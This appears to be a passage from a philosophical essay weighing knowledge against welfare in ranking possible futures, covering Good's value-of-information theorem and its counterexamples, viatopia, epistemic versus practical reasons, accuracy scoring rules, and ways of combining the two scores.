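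Information can still make things worse in particular cases. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives an example in which someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so she plans to stay in. If she learns that it isn't raining, the average for going out rises to 10 and she goes out. But if it is windy, she gets 6 instead of 8, although what she learned was true. She should still want to know whether it is raining, because finding out raises her expected value from 8 to about 9.3.

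### When free information does harm

Good's proof assumes that the information is free and true, that the person receiving it responds as standard decision theory recommends, and that learning it doesn't change what the options are worth. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a choice between a crime novel and a biography. Reading a plot summary before choosing would reveal the villain and spoil the novel, so a reader may reasonably prefer to choose without it.

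Another condition is that exactly one of the things she might learn is true, whatever the facts are. Pettigrew gives an example that violates this condition, with four equally likely possibilities that we can imagine as places numbered 1 to 4 in order around a circle. Wherever she is, she learns only that she isn't at the opposite place. She can bet that her number is odd or that it is even, and either bet gains 4 if she is right and loses 6 if she is wrong. Without the information she would decline both, since each is worth −1 on average. But if she is at place 2, she learns that she is at 1, 2 or 3, so she bets on odd and loses. The same happens at every other place, so with the information she is certain to lose 6.

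In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem may be false, even though it sounds like a platitude. They think we should make what we do depend on the answer to a question, and that gathering information first is rational only when it is a way of doing that.

The theorem also fails for some people who can't rank every outcome. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that under the decision theories they find plausible, it does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires. For example, the planner who accepts stochastic dominance prefers the sweetened gamble (B+ on heads, A+ on tails) to the plain one (A on heads, B on tails). But if she sees how the coin landed before choosing, she may pick A over B+ on heads and B over A+ on tails, since she can't rank either pair. Her policy would then have the same prospects as the plain gamble, which is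 worse than the sweetened gamble she would have chosen without looking. She could avoid this by settling on the sweetened gamble in advance and sticking to it, but how people should handle decisions made in sequence is controversial.

If knowledge matters only as a means to welfare, A is better as long as the scores cover each whole future. B may be better if they cover only an early stage. Suppose A's welfare stays at 90 in each generation, while B's knowledge raises its welfare by 5 points a generation, from 70 to a maximum of 100. B then has higher welfare than A from the sixth generation and a higher running total from the eleventh.

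### Not knowing what is good

People can be ignorant about morality as well as about facts. Suppose the planner gives equal credence to a theory on which *k* is 1/10 and one on which it is 10. To choose between A and B now, she would have to decide how the two theories' units compare. But if she first learned for certain which theory was right, she would choose A when *k* was 1/10 and B when it was 10. Whichever theory is true, no other plan does better by that theory's standards, so she can see the value of finding out without putting the theories on a common scale.

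This argument is weaker if her evidence about morality is unreliable. She might then choose B when *k* is really 1/10, so on the theory with the lower *k*, it would be better to choose A regardless of the evidence. To decide whether fallible moral inquiry is worthwhile, she may need to compare the theories after all.

Williams (2013) argues in *Promoting Value As Such* that we can promote value without first settling what is most valuable. Other things being equal, at least some people are likely to recognise valuable states of affairs, pursue them because they are valuable, and succeed. We therefore have some reason to help others, or our own future selves, recognise what is valuable, care about it and achieve it. Williams holds that this reason is justified independently of other moral claims.

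William MacAskill's idea of "viatopia" applies similar reasoning to a whole society. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines viatopia as a state of the world in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they may be. A near-best outcome has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible one. MacAskill thinks that we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, and that committing to a particular vision today would therefore be a great mistake.

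Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) compares society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. The essay adapts John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want. A society might benefit from scientific knowledge, material abundance, the ability to avoid war and a low risk of catastrophe, whatever future its members aim for. Forethought presents viatopia as a goal for the transition to AI that far exceeds human abilities, when people may have to make many high-stakes decisions at once.

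People with different moral theories could favour viatopia for different reasons. A hedonist wants future people to understand what makes conscious beings happy, and a Kantian wants them to understand what they owe one another. Each may also think that if her view is true, a society that reflects carefully is more likely to discover it. Someone who doubts her own view would also want people to correct her mistakes.

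It is harder to get agreement from someone who is certain of her view and expects others to reject it. She might prefer to settle the future now, unless she thinks later generations will compromise with people like her. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* discusses the optimistic view that, in good enough conditions, even a dictator would probably work out what makes the future valuable and pursue it. MacAskill thinks that future people are unlikely to converge on the best outcomes by default, which is one reason to try to create better conditions.

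If A and B are complete futures, no choices remain in either, so we can't use viatopia to rank them. If they are stages, B's knowledge counts in its favour, but a score of 80 doesn't show that B is a viatopia. Its people might understand physics very well and still be dogmatic about ethics or close to war.

### Bad aims and unforeseen discoveries

Knowledge also helps people with bad aims. Good's theorem uses the decision-maker's own utilities to calculate expected value, so it applies to malicious people too. Suppose the person facing the original gamble is a saboteur, whose gains equal everyone else's losses. The gamble is worth −20 to him, so without the test he declines it and nobody gains or loses. With the test, he takes it whenever everyone else will lose 100, which happens with probability 0.4. The free test therefore lowers the expected value for everyone else from 0 to −40.

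Williams's argument therefore depends on people being more likely to use our help for good ends than for bad ones. This is more likely to hold when we help people recognise what is valuable than when we only help them get what they want. Forethought's list includes scientific knowledge and technology, which can be used for almost any aim, but also the ability to avoid war, which would limit some of the harm.

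Karl Popper argued that if human knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* uses this point against saturationism, MacAskill's proposal that additional lives of the same kind add less and less value. Saturationism ranks futures using a map of possible experiences, which MacAskill built to fit present moral judgements. Cosmos Institute objects that people learn which lives are worth living by trying them, in what John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living", and that most of the people who will do so have not been born.

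The objection is weaker against viatopia, which doesn't specify a destination. But it limits what we can infer from Good's theorem. To calculate what an inquiry is worth, we have to list its possible results and decide what we would do after each one. Nobody in 1800 could have done this for research into radioactivity. So the case for such research has to rest on how useful past discoveries have been. For the same reason, a knowledge score based on today's questions would miss much of what the people of B might know.

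Popper recommended "piecemeal engineering", which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time without a vision of the ideal society. Forethought replies that this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arise at once. For example, it doesn't settle whether to develop AI quickly to cure diseases, or slowly so that we become wiser and safer first.

### Knowledge as part of welfare

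On objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit mentions knowledge as a possible item, along with moral goodness, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty. If knowledge is on the list, having it makes a person's life go better even if it is never useful.

Cases of happy ignorance are the usual evidence for such theories. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and many people say they would refuse to plug in. Shelly Kagan described a businessman who dies content, falsely believing that his family love him and his colleagues respect him. His life seems to have gone worse than that of a man who felt the same but whose beliefs were true.

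An opponent could explain the businessman's case by his desires, since he wanted to be loved and not just to believe that he was. The two explanations have different implications for someone with no interest in astronomy. On an objective-list theory that includes all knowledge, learning the distance to Neptune makes her better off even if she doesn't care about it. Critics find it strange that something could be good for a person who would never value it, however well she understood it.

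The businessman's mistake is also about his own life. People in Future A could understand little about physics or history while knowing exactly who loves them. So cases like his give little reason to think that people in A would benefit from the kind of knowledge that B has more of.

If the welfare scores already include knowledge, A is better, but the stipulated figures then limit how much knowledge can count toward welfare. Suppose welfare is a weighted average of knowledge and everything else that is good for people, each scored from 0 to 100. Because A's knowledge is only 20, its welfare can reach 90 only if knowledge gets at most an eighth of the weight. Someone who gives knowledge a quarter of the weight would say that A's welfare can't be above 80, even if A is perfect in every other way.

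She might reply that 90 and 70 must measure only happiness, so we have to add knowledge to get welfare. On that reading, B has more welfare than A if knowledge has more than a quarter of the weight. Two people could therefore accept the same objective-list theory and rank the futures differently, because they disagree about what 90 and 70 measure.

### Knowledge as good in itself

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross argued that knowledge is good in itself. He asked readers to imagine two universes that are equal in virtue, in pleasure, and in how much of the pleasure goes to the virtuous. In one, people understand the nature and laws of the universe much better. Ross thought nobody could doubt that this universe is better. Since the two are alike in the other goods he mentions, the difference in value seems to come from the understanding.

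One difficulty is that we may not set aside the usual benefits of knowledge. People who understand nature can generally prevent famines and cure diseases, and this may affect our judgement even when Ross tells us that pleasure is equal. Another difficulty is that an objective-list theorist can agree with Ross that the universe with more understanding is better, but explain this by saying that people who understand more have better lives.

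The two views can disagree when knowledge makes someone's life worse overall. Suppose a woman learns a painful truth, and even on an objective-list theory the pain outweighs the benefit to her of knowing it. Other things being equal, her learning it makes the outcome worse if knowledge matters only through welfare, but could make it better if knowledge is also good in itself. The views may also count knowledge differently. When a million people learn a theorem that others have already proved, an objective-list theorist can count a million benefits, while someone who cares about how much humanity understands might think that nearly all the value came with the first proof.

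One can consistently hold that knowledge is part of welfare and that it also has value apart from anyone's welfare. Counting it both in welfare and as a separate good would then not be a mistake, as long as the separate weight covered only the second kind of value.

Valuing knowledge for its own sake also changes which inquiries are worthwhile. Pettigrew describes Graham Oddie's theorem that, under conditions like those of Good's theorem, gathering free evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's credences. The test that was right 55 per cent of the time was useless for deciding whether to gamble, but it would lower the person's expected Brier penalty from 0.24 to about 0.238. If accuracy is good in itself, this tiny improvement gives her a reason to take the test.

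Skipper, in *Unifying Epistemic and Practical Rationality*, finds it more plausible that true beliefs are valuable because they help us achieve our goals, even if the goal is only to satisfy our curiosity. Skipper adds that the philosophers usually cited as believing that truth has intrinsic value seem to concede that its value depends on our goals and interests. Trivial truths also make intrinsic value doubtful, since it is hard to see how a future could be better just because someone in it knows whether the number of herrings in the Pacific is odd or even.

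Ross could reply that his universes differ in how well their inhabitants understand general laws, which he valued more than knowledge of isolated facts. If so, a measure that counted every true belief equally would not measure the good he had in mind.

Even if Ross is right, his comparison doesn't settle whether B is better than A. His universes are equal in pleasure, so the judgement that one is better shows only that extra understanding has some value. B is better than A only if its 60 extra points of knowledge are worth more than the 20 points of welfare it lacks. Ross also thought that knowledge is more valuable than pleasure, but his comparison of the two universes doesn't support that claim.

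### Standards that may not combine

Some philosophers think there are epistemic verdicts and practical verdicts but no overall verdict. *Ought to believe, simpliciter* (Booth 2022) quotes Richard Feldman's argument for this view about belief. Feldman says that, having distinguished the senses of "ought", "we can't put the various senses back together again." He associates each kind of "ought" with a kind of value, such as moral, practical or epistemic value. An overall "ought" would need a value that combined these, and he sees no uniquely correct way to combine them.

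David Copp takes a similar view of morality and self-interest. In *The Ring of Gyges* (2009), he says that neither overrides the other when they conflict, and that there is never an overall verdict about which action is required. Case quotes him on this in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*.

In *The Epistemic vs. the Practical*, Kauppinen rejects Copp's view about action but defends a parallel view about belief. In one example, your partner Phil has been sober for eight months after years of struggling with alcohol. He stumbles home at two in the morning with wine on his sleeve and says that a visiting speaker spilled it. The evidence suggests that he has been drinking, but perhaps a loving partner should give him the benefit of the doubt. Kauppinen thinks both demands have authority, so others can fairly criticize you whichever way you respond.

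Booth argues against combining Feldman's view with the idea that epistemic duties are like moral ones, in that anyone who breaks one without an excuse is blameworthy. Suppose the evidence requires someone to believe a claim, and morality requires her to suspend judgement. If she may follow either standard without blame, she can break a duty blamelessly. Booth thinks that blaming her whatever she does already means judging her from a standpoint that includes both standards.

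Selim Berker, who compares practical and epistemic reasons to oil and water, gives a more specific argument that the two don't mix. If someone has equally strong practical reasons to drink lassi and to drink kefir, she may choose either. But if her evidence for a claim is as strong as her evidence against it, she may not pick a side and should suspend judgement.

### Weighing evidence against a million dollars

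In *An Instrumentalist Account of How to Weigh Epistemic and Practical Reasons*, Steglich-Petersen and Skipper argue that epistemic and practical reasons can be weighed against each other because both concern means to ends. Their example is Dr. Fisch, a fisherman with good evidence that the herring will arrive early this year. A billionaire offers him $1,000,000 to believe they will arrive late, and we can suppose Dr. Fisch has some way of changing his mind.

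On their account, how strong a reason we have to take some means depends on how much reason we have to pursue the end and how likely the means is to achieve it. Evidence is only part of a reason for belief, because it affects how likely a belief is to be true but not how much its truth matters. Comparing Dr. Fisch's evidence directly with the money is therefore like comparing the chance of getting a promotion with the whole case for spending time with one's family.

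We can fill in the example by multiplying the two factors. Suppose the evidence makes an early arrival 90 per cent likely.

| Value to Dr. Fisch of being right | Believing "early" | Believing "late" |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $45,000 | $1,005,000 |
| $2,000,000 | $1,800,000 | $1,200,000 |

He has more reason to believe "late" unless being right is worth over $1,250,000 to him. The evidence is the same in both rows.

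Steglich-Petersen and Skipper explain Berker's contrast by assuming that avoiding a false belief generally matters more than gaining a true one. On that assumption, when the evidence is evenly balanced, suspending judgement best serves the combined aim of gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones.

Berker also raised a problem for weighing in two steps, first comparing the evidence and then adding the practical reasons. Suppose something terrible will happen if you believe a claim. If the evidence is balanced, it favours suspending judgement, so you should suspend. If the evidence strongly supports the claim, it favours belief, which you have to avoid. If only the best-supported attitude got credit from the evidence, disbelief and suspension would now tie, and you would be allowed to disbelieve the claim just because the evidence for it had improved. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper answer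 that every attitude should get credit in proportion to its support. Suspension then beats disbelief in both cases.

Their account implies that a few dollars could be reason enough to believe something against the evidence, if the subject is sufficiently uninteresting. They accept this, but think it will rarely happen, because deceiving oneself takes effort and one false belief tends to lead to others.

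In a later paper, Skipper objects that reducing epistemic rationality to practical rationality is circular. On the usual theory, an act is rational if no alternative has a higher expected utility, calculated with the credences that it is rational to have. The theory uses rational credences because people's actual credences may be foolish. In one example, Charlie has often eaten soap and hated it, but is still confident that the next bar will taste great. If rational belief were a kind of rational action, a set of credences would be rational if no alternative had a higher expected utility, again calculated with rational credences, so rational credence would be defined in terms of itself.

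Skipper avoids the circle by starting from evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. These probabilities are supposed to be facts about the evidence that don't depend on what anyone ought to believe. Together with a person's utilities, they determine which credences are rational, and those credences then help determine which acts are rational. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper's account can avoid the circle in the same way, as long as the 90 per cent in Dr. Fisch's case is an evidential probability and not the credence he ought to have. Critics such as Susanna Rinard object that this relies on a constitutive connection between rationality and evidence, which many pragmatists had hoped to do without.

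### What to believe and which outcome is better

Whether Dr. Fisch should believe "late" is a different question from whether it would be good if he did. An outcome in which he is wrong about the herring and a million dollars richer may be better than one in which he is right and no richer, even if the false belief is irrational. Someone who agrees with Kauppinen that no overall "ought" governs belief can accept this and still rank Futures A and B. What people believe is one feature of each future, and choosing between the futures doesn't require anyone to believe something against the evidence.

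Feldman's argument threatens the ranking more because it concerns values as well as beliefs. If there is no uniquely correct way to combine epistemic and practical value, there may be no fact about whether A or B is better overall. But many ways of combining the two could be acceptable, and they could still give the same ranking whenever one future has more of both goods.

A stricter pluralist might deny that there are any overall verdicts when the two values conflict. The best-known objection to this kind of pluralism is Chang's argument from lopsided comparisons, which Case cites but doesn't discuss. Suppose a society could prevent a famine only by losing its record of how many herrings someone counted one afternoon. The practical gain is enormous and the epistemic loss is trivial, so preventing the famine seems better overall, not just by a practical standard. A pluralist who agrees has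 allowed the two values to combine in at least one case of conflict.

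## Scoring whole futures on knowledge and welfare together

Scoring Futures A and B requires turning millions of beliefs into one knowledge score and then combining that score with welfare. Existing measures of accuracy are hard to use for the first step because philosophers designed them to compare people who have views on the same propositions, and the people of B have views on questions that nobody in A has considered.

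### Adding up accuracy

Suppose someone forms a credence of 0.5 in one answer to a new question. Her Brier penalty, the squared distance between her credence and the truth, is 0.25 whether that answer is true or false. If we measure her knowledge by adding up her penalties, the new belief makes her total worse, and no new belief could improve it because the smallest possible penalty is 0. If we instead add up 1 minus each penalty, the new belief raises her total by 0.75, and even a belief with the largest possible penalty, 1, wouldn't lower it.

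The two methods always agree about people who have views on the same propositions. They disagree when the number of beliefs varies, because they put the zero point, at which a belief adds nothing, in different places. The same problem arises for welfare in population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist. On the total view, an extra person makes the world better if her welfare is above zero, so it matters which lives have zero welfare. If the population is fixed, moving the zero point changes every total by the same amount and doesn't affect the ranking.

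*Epistemic Expansions* (Carr 2015) examines several ways of scoring people who have views on different propositions. Adding up penalties for inaccuracy implies that people should have no views except on matters they can be certain about, such as logical truths. Averaging the penalties has a similar result. In one of Carr's examples, someone has credence 0.8 in a truth and 0.2 in its negation, so her average penalty is 0.04. She then forms a credence of 0.6 in another truth and 0.4 in its negation. Her average penalty rises to 0.10, although she has only added a view that leans the right way. Given her own credences, she would expect a lower average if she gave up the new view, and a lower one still if she kept only the views she was certain of.

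Adding up 1 minus each penalty avoids this, but it makes having no view as bad as being certain of a falsehood. Someone with no view on a claim would then gain a point by becoming certain of both the claim and its negation, since one of the two must be true.

One compromise is to treat having no view like being undecided, by subtracting each penalty from 0.25. A new belief then raises the score if it is better than a guess and lowers it if it is worse. This works for a yes-or-no question, but suppose an object must be exactly one of three colours. Whichever colour it is, someone with credence 0.5 in each has a total penalty of 0.75, while someone with credence 1/3 in each has about 0.67. Having no view would then count as worse than spreading one's confidence evenly. Carr suggests setting the zero at the even spread. But if we divide red into scarlet and crimson, there are four possibilities,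 and the undecided credence in red rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Carr accepts that the zero may be partly arbitrary, because it depends on which possibilities the scorer distinguishes.

Another option is to give someone who has no view on a proposition a range of scores, one for each credence she might have had. Her range would contain the range of anyone who shared her views and had extra ones, so neither person would ever rank above the other. Carr thinks this leaves too much unranked. Someone who keeps all her credences and adds only perfectly accurate ones surely hasn't become worse off.

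### Many faint beliefs or a few good ones

Suppose one person has credence 0.9 in each of ten truths, and another has credence 0.51 in each of a thousand truths. The table compares them on four measures.

| Measure | Ten truths at 0.9 | A thousand truths at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Total of minus the penalty | −0.1 | −240.1 |
| Total of 1 minus the penalty | 9.9 | 759.9 |
| Total of 0.25 minus the penalty | 2.4 | 9.9 |
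| Average penalty | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The person with a thousand faint inklings does better on the two measures that reward accurate beliefs and add up the rewards. In population ethics, the total view implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than any population of very happy people, which Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Talbot's *Repugnant Accuracy* discusses the version about beliefs, which Carr had pointed out. It compares near-certainty about all the wisdom humanity will ever acquire with a vast number of slight inklings about whether there is a particle at some arbitrary place and time. If rewards for accuracy add up, enough inklings are better than all that wisdom.

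The measures that avoid this conclusion have their own problems. If we score people by their total or average penalty, someone who is certain of one truth and has no other beliefs does as well as someone who knows everything, and better than someone who is almost certain of every truth.

We could raise the zero point so that only credences above 0.9 in a truth add to a person's score. A credence of 0.89 in a truth would then score −0.0021, and certainty in a falsehood would score −0.99. Adding 472 truths held at 0.89 would therefore lower the person's score more than adding one falsehood held with certainty.

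Another approach gives each belief less weight the more beliefs a person has. Suppose a truth believed with certainty scores 1, a falsehood believed with certainty scores −1, and we divide the total by the number of beliefs plus 100. A hundred such truths score 0.5, and beliefs worth 0.01 each score less than 0.01 in total, however many there are. But adding a hundred beliefs worth 0.1 each to the hundred truths lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.37, while adding one such falsehood instead lowers it only to 0.49. Talbot finds it absurd that adding good beliefs could be worse than adding a bad one.

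Richard Pettigrew accepts the repugnant conclusion about beliefs because he thinks every way of avoiding it is just as implausible. If someone is unsure which measure is right and gives each some weight, the measures that add up rewards may still determine the choice. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that when someone maximises expected moral value in population ethics, the total view and a variant with a raised zero increasingly determine the choice as the number of lives grows, even if that person has little credence in them. The same reasoning seems to apply to beliefs, since totals grow with the number of beliefs and averages don't.

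### Trivial truths

Talbot's own solution is that some truths aren't worth knowing. He concludes that boring beliefs must have either no value or infinitesimal value, so no number of them could equal one interesting belief. Giving them a small weight isn't enough, because if each had a billionth of the weight of an interesting belief, more than a billion of them would still outweigh it. This solution doesn't work in population ethics, because it would require saying that some people's happiness hardly matters.

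Whether boring beliefs have no value or infinitesimal value affects whether a single number can measure knowledge. If their value is infinitesimal, we would rank people by their interesting beliefs and use boring ones only to break ties. No real-valued function can represent this lexicographic ranking if scores for interesting beliefs vary continuously. Giving boring beliefs no value avoids this problem, but then someone who knows everything is no better off epistemically than someone who knows only everything interesting.

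Weights of zero also weaken the accuracy argument for obeying the laws of probability. Someone whose credences about an arbitrary particle break these laws could switch to credences that obey them and are sure to be more accurate. But if the particle has zero weight, the extra accuracy doesn't make her state of mind better. Talbot thinks accuracy therefore can't explain why all of a person's credences should be coherent.

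If there are enough interesting questions, inklings about them could still outweigh a smaller body of real knowledge. Talbot thinks this version of the conclusion is easier to accept. He leaves open what makes a topic interesting, and whether that depends on practical concerns.

Pettigrew might say that the intuition about human wisdom is mistaken. Talbot replies that a measure has to track something recognisably good. We could measure the minutes people spend watching paint dry and work out which rules maximise them, but this would give nobody a reason to follow those rules.

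A planner could avoid choosing a zero by scoring both futures on the same fixed list of questions, weighted by importance. However, she would have to decide which questions to include and what credence to assign when people have no view. Using an infinite list wouldn't solve the problem of which questions to include. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) gives examples in which credences over infinitely many propositions obey the laws of probability, yet other credences are sure to have better total accuracy. This can't happen with a finite list and the usual measures of accuracy.

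### Trading one false belief for many true ones

Any total also allows gains on some questions to make up for losses on others. If a true belief is worth *R* and a false one is worth −*W*, two truths and a falsehood are together worth 2*R* − *W*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Selim Berker argues in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (2013) that such trades should not be used to judge whether a belief is justified.

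His main example, which comes from Roderick Firth and Richard Fumerton, is an atheist scientist who needs a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers. He is too bad a liar to pretend, but if he could make himself believe in God, he would get the money and discover many important truths. A hundred new truths would outweigh one falsehood even if a falsehood were ten times as bad as a truth is good, yet his belief in God would clearly be unjustified.

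Berker compares this to John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons when it lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. Most people accept some trades of that kind, such as letting one person die to save five, but Berker thinks no trade between propositions can justify a belief. Counting only important truths doesn't avoid the problem, since the scientist's discoveries would be important.

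One reply is to count only what a person believes now, which makes the scientist's later discoveries irrelevant. Berker asks why true beliefs should have value today but not tomorrow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* describes views that ignore all of a belief's effects, and says some philosophers doubt that such views are consequentialist.

Berker limits his claim to the evaluation of individual beliefs. A planner can still count the extra knowledge that results from an irrational belief, as in Greaves's garden example.

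A community can also learn more when some of its members don't follow the evidence. In a model by Philip Kitcher, researchers choose between research programmes. Suppose one more researcher would raise a popular programme's chance of success from 0.80 to 0.81 and a neglected one's from 0.30 to 0.40. Someone who wants to be part of a successful programme joins the popular one, but the community gains more if she joins the other. Miriam Solomon argues that bias and stubbornness among geologists helped them discover plate tectonics by spreading their efforts more widely. A score for what a society knows would give it credit for that discovery, but a score for how well-founded its members' confidence was might not.

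### Adding the two scores

Suppose we have a knowledge score that we trust. The simplest way to combine it with welfare is a weighted average. This is the earlier formula, welfare plus *k* times knowledge, with the weights rescaled to add up to 1. A is better only if *k* is below one third, which means that welfare has more than 75 per cent of the weight. At 80 per cent, A leads by 76 to 72.

Adding scores assumes that a point of knowledge is worth the same however much welfare there is. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa give a condition for this, called additive independence. It applies to someone whose ranking of gambles satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and it requires her to be indifferent between any two gambles that give the same chances of each level of welfare and the same chances of each level of knowledge, however the levels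 are paired.

We can test this by comparing two gambles on a fair coin. The first yields either welfare 90 and knowledge 80 or welfare 70 and knowledge 20. The second yields either A or B. In both gambles, welfare is equally likely to be 90 or 70, and knowledge is equally likely to be 80 or 20. The table shows how three formulas score them. The third formula is 100 − (100 − welfare) × (100 − knowledge) / 100.

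| Formula | High on both | Low on both | Average | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 85 | 45 | 65 | 55 | 75 | 65 |
| Product | 7,200 | 1,400 | 4,300 | 1,800 | 5,600 | 3,700 |
| Shortfall formula | 98 | 76 | 87 | 92 | 94 | 93 |

Someone might think each good matters more when the other is present, for example because happiness is worth more to people who understand their lives. She should prefer the gamble between a future high on both and one low on both, which scores higher under the product. Someone who thinks either good can largely make up for a lack of the other should prefer the gamble between A and B, which scores higher under the shortfall formula. Only someone who is indifferent between the two gambles can add the scores.

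However, a preference for one gamble doesn't prove that the goods interact. A planner might think that overall value is the equal-weight average but be cautious about risk. The gamble between A and B has outcomes worth 55 and 75, while the other has outcomes worth 45 and 85. If she averages the square roots of these values, the gamble between A and B scores 8.04 and the other 7.96. Harsanyi and Sen disagreed about whether this caution belongs in a measure of value.

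Asking people to compare pairs of options is a common way to estimate weights, but it can miss part of what they value. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study how people want an automated decision rule to behave. Someone might want a rule to avoid harming one group disproportionately, but whether the rule does so depends on all its decisions together. Answers about one decision at a time can fail to show this priority. The same could be true of futures. If it matters how evenly knowledge is spread across a society, asking about each group separately won't reveal it.

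Flanigan and Si also point out that people who must choose one option may answer arbitrarily when their priorities conflict. In their simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Flanigan and Si keep a person's priorities separate, whereas Keeney and Raiffa combine them into one utility function.

### Multiplying them

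B has the higher product of welfare and knowledge. But if we add 200 to every knowledge score, so that A has 220 and B has 280, A has the higher product, by 19,800 to 19,600, although neither future has changed. Adding 200 to knowledge before multiplying is the same as adding 200 times welfare to the original product, so welfare has much more influence on the new score. Any addition above 190 reverses the ranking.

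With a weighted sum, by contrast, moving the zero of the knowledge scale changes both futures' totals by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Stretching the scale can change the ranking unless the weights change too. Stretching doesn't affect how a product ranks futures, since it multiplies every score by the same number, but moving a zero can. A product therefore needs zeros that aren't just conventions, and we have seen how hard it is to find one for knowledge. If zero is the accuracy of a guess, a badly misinformed society has negative knowledge, and if its people are also miserable enough to have negative welfare, the product of the two scores is positive.

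For outcomes that are certain to happen, adding the logarithms of the two scores gives the same ranking as multiplying them, but the two formulas can rank gambles differently. The product ranks the gamble between high on both and low on both above the other gamble, while the sum of logarithms ranks them equally, because 7,200 × 1,400 equals 1,800 × 5,600. So someone could rank all futures by the product and still satisfy Keeney and Raiffa's condition, which means we can't infer from her ranking of A and B whether she thinks the goods interact.

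A product also implies that a future with perfect welfare and no knowledge is worth nothing. Keeney and Raiffa describe a more flexible formula for people whose attitude to gambles over either good alone doesn't depend on the level of the other. With both goods on scales from 0 to 1, it is

*a* × welfare + *b* × knowledge + *c* × welfare × knowledge,

where *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. The weighted sum is the case where *c* is 0, and the product is the case where *a* and *b* are 0. If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.4, A scores about 0.47 and B about 0.66, while the blissfully ignorant future scores 0.4.

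Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* uses a product to explain how a single flaw could cost a future most of its value. A world of happy and free clones, for example, might fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. In the paper's toy model, value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the expected product is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th scores about 0.48. On these assumptions, fewer than one future in fifty reaches 0.24, half the 99.9th-percentile score.

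The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the expected product would be one sixth, more than five times as high. Knowledge, health and freedom might well be linked in this way. If the factors were independent but each ranged from 0.5 to 1, the expected product would be about 0.24.

Forethought supports the model by comparing it to individual wellbeing. Someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money but severe depression may have a life much closer to the average than to the best. This suggests that some goods interact strongly, but not that lacking any one of them entirely would make everything else worthless.

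### Wholes and their parts

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. For example, he thought that a beautiful object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and that mere consciousness also has little value, but that someone's awareness of the object's beauty can be very good. Similarly, he thought that knowledge had little or no value by itself but contributed greatly to the value of the best things.

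Someone who agreed with Moore about knowledge could set *b* close to 0 and make *c* large in Keeney and Raiffa's formula. A single number is therefore still possible if there are organic unities, but it can't be calculated by scoring each good separately and adding the results.

Interactions between welfare and knowledge can make a single number harder to find. Two futures with the same total welfare and knowledge might differ in value because in one, people enjoy what they understand, while in the other, the happy people are ignorant and the learned ones are miserable. A formula that uses only the two totals would score them the same. A planner would need to score each life's combination of welfare and knowledge before adding up the scores.

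Philosophers also disagree about where the extra value comes from. Moore thought the parts keep the same value wherever they appear, and the whole has additional value of its own. Others think a part can become more valuable when combined with certain other parts, so that pleasure is worth more when it comes from understanding. The two views can still agree on every future's score.

### Counting knowledge twice

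If welfare already includes some of the value of knowledge, adding a separate knowledge score can give knowledge more weight than intended. Suppose welfare is itself a weighted average, with a tenth of the weight on knowledge and the rest on everything else that is good for people. A planner thinks knowledge should have 30 per cent of the weight overall, so she gives welfare a weight of 0.7 and knowledge 0.3. Future B then scores higher than Future A, by 73 to 69. But the welfare score includes another 0.07 for knowledge, so knowledge has 37 per cent of the weight. To give it 30 per cent, she should set welfare's weight at about 0.78 and knowledge's at 0.22. Future A then scores higher, by about 74 to 72.

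In a product, by contrast, counting knowledge once by itself and again inside welfare squares its factor. A knowledge level of 0.2 would then multiply the value of the future by 0.04.

Counting only happiness as welfare prevents this, but a planner can still double-count knowledge that makes people happier. A vaccine's benefits already appear in the happiness of those it protects, so if she gives medical knowledge a high importance weight because it saves lives, she counts those benefits again. The weights should reflect only the value the knowledge would have if people were equally happy without it.

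Forethought observes that the main theories of wellbeing currently have fairly similar implications for how to help people, since education and health usually improve lives on all of them. Their implications could differ sharply for a future of "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no knowledge or friendships. If welfare means happiness, such a future could score 100 for welfare and 0 for knowledge. If welfare also includes knowledge, its welfare score is lower, and adding a separate knowledge score might count its lack of knowledge against it twice.

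A measure of accuracy already rewards people for being more confident of truths, so a separate score for confidence would also count the same thing twice. But accuracy doesn't measure how well people's evidence supports their beliefs, so a score for that would add something new.
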